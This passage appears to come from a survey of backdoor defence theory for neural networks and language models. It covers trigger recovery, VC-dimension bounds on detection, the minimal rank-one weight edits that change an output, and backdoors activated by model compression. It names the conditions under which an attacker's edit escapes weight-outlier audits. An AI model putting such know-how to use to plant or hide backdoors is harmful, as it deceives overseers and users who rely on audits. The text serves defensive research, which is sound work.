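In another experiment, the defender got the labels by running an existing search method on the backdoored model and checking which inputs triggered the backdoor. Each trigger was a combination of one to ten strings that all had to be present. For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed to succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search was also given the backdoor's response,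 which a real auditor might not know.

Khilar regards the recovery of trigger tokens from fine-tuned models as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. Both results concern backdoors installed by training, but Khilar's method uses no labelled triggers, so Kaneko's theorem doesn't explain why the method works or guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

### The complexity of the model and the defender's confidence

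Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study an attacker who may choose the backdoored function directly. The defender sees the function and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. The game draws the trigger at random from the ordinary inputs. As Khilar reports it, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)).

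Here ε is the largest share of inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the original, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class F of allowed functions is by the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules of the form "yes if the number is above some cutoff" has dimension 1, because no cutoff gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

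Under this formula, rarer backdoors are easier to defend against because they have little effect on random samples. The defender can collect the suspect function's answers on somewhat fewer than 1/ε random inputs, and these answers will probably all be normal. The defender then finds a function in the class that fits them and compares its prediction for the input in question with the suspect function's answer. If the two disagree, the input probably triggers the backdoor. A more flexible class needs more samples to determine the normal behaviour, so the error grows with VC(F) × ε. For a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the error is on the order of 1 in 10,000.

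A large language model's dimension is probably in the billions or higher. For a backdoor that affects one prompt in a million, the formula gives one half, which is no better than guessing. A long secret phrase can be rare enough for the bound to become useful again, but the defender would have to find a well-fitting function among all those a huge network can express. According to Kaneko, Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable. They also show that, assuming obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of moderate size. A defender can therefore take reassurance from the bound only for fairly simple classes, such as decision trees.

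Khilar mentions two more theoretical limits. Pichler and colleagues relate detection from the weights to the amount of poisoned data and how much it differed from clean data. Xian and colleagues show that a backdoor necessarily harms normal behaviour more when its trigger resembles common inputs. Both results suggest that attackers do best with a rare trigger and little poisoned data, although Khilar's statistic is weakest on triggers made of common words.

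### The smallest change that can alter an output

If every effective change had to be large, an auditor could rely on its size to reveal it. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate how small a change to one layer can be. Suppose a layer's matrix W receives the vector z for a certain input, and its output has to change by r to produce the desired answer. The smallest change that achieves this is

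ΔW = r zᵀ / ‖z‖².

The smallest change to a layer's weight matrix that adds r to its output on input z has rank one, and its singular value is ‖r‖/‖z‖. A ROME edit with key z and correction r can't have a smaller singular value than this. If the outputs for several inputs must change, the smallest weight change has rank at most the number of those inputs. The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that a desired final output corresponds to a specific r.

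Combined with the detection threshold, the formula gives the largest change an attacker can make without leaving an outlier. If an n by n matrix behaves like noise with standard deviation σ, its output for z normally has length σ√n‖z‖. The change produces an outlier only if ‖r‖/‖z‖ is greater than σ√n, so r must be longer than the layer's normal output for that input. For an MLP writer with four times as many inputs as outputs, r must be about 1.4 times as long as the normal output. An auditor without the base model can therefore expect to miss an efficient change that merely adjusts a layer's output, however much it affects the final answer.

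As with ROME, protecting other inputs makes the change larger. If their outputs must stay exactly the same, the change can act only on the part of z that lies outside the space those inputs span. If that part accounts for a tenth of z's squared length, the singular value has to be √10, or about 3.2, times as large. If the other inputs span the whole space, no exact solution exists, and the attacker has to accept some effect on ordinary text.

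Evans and Tanner give a looser bound for changes to several layers at once. Let γ be the margin, the gap in score between the model's chosen answer and the next best one, and let L be the most the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. A change that alters the answer must have a total size (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) of at least γ/(√2 L). If γ is 5 and L is 50, the minimum is about 0.07.

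An auditor could use this bound to certify that a small weight difference can't have altered a particular answer, but could also run both models on that input and compare. The bound would be more useful for triggers nobody has thought of, but the auditor doesn't know the margin for those inputs. Where two answers nearly tie, the margin is close to zero, so a very small weight change can be enough to alter the answer.

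Evans and Tanner apply these formulas to backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the model. They derive compression levels too mild to activate such a backdoor. They also show experimentally that replacing a matrix with a low-rank approximation can activate one in a model that behaves normally at full precision. An auditor should therefore test the compressed version that people will run, even if the full-precision model has passed every check.
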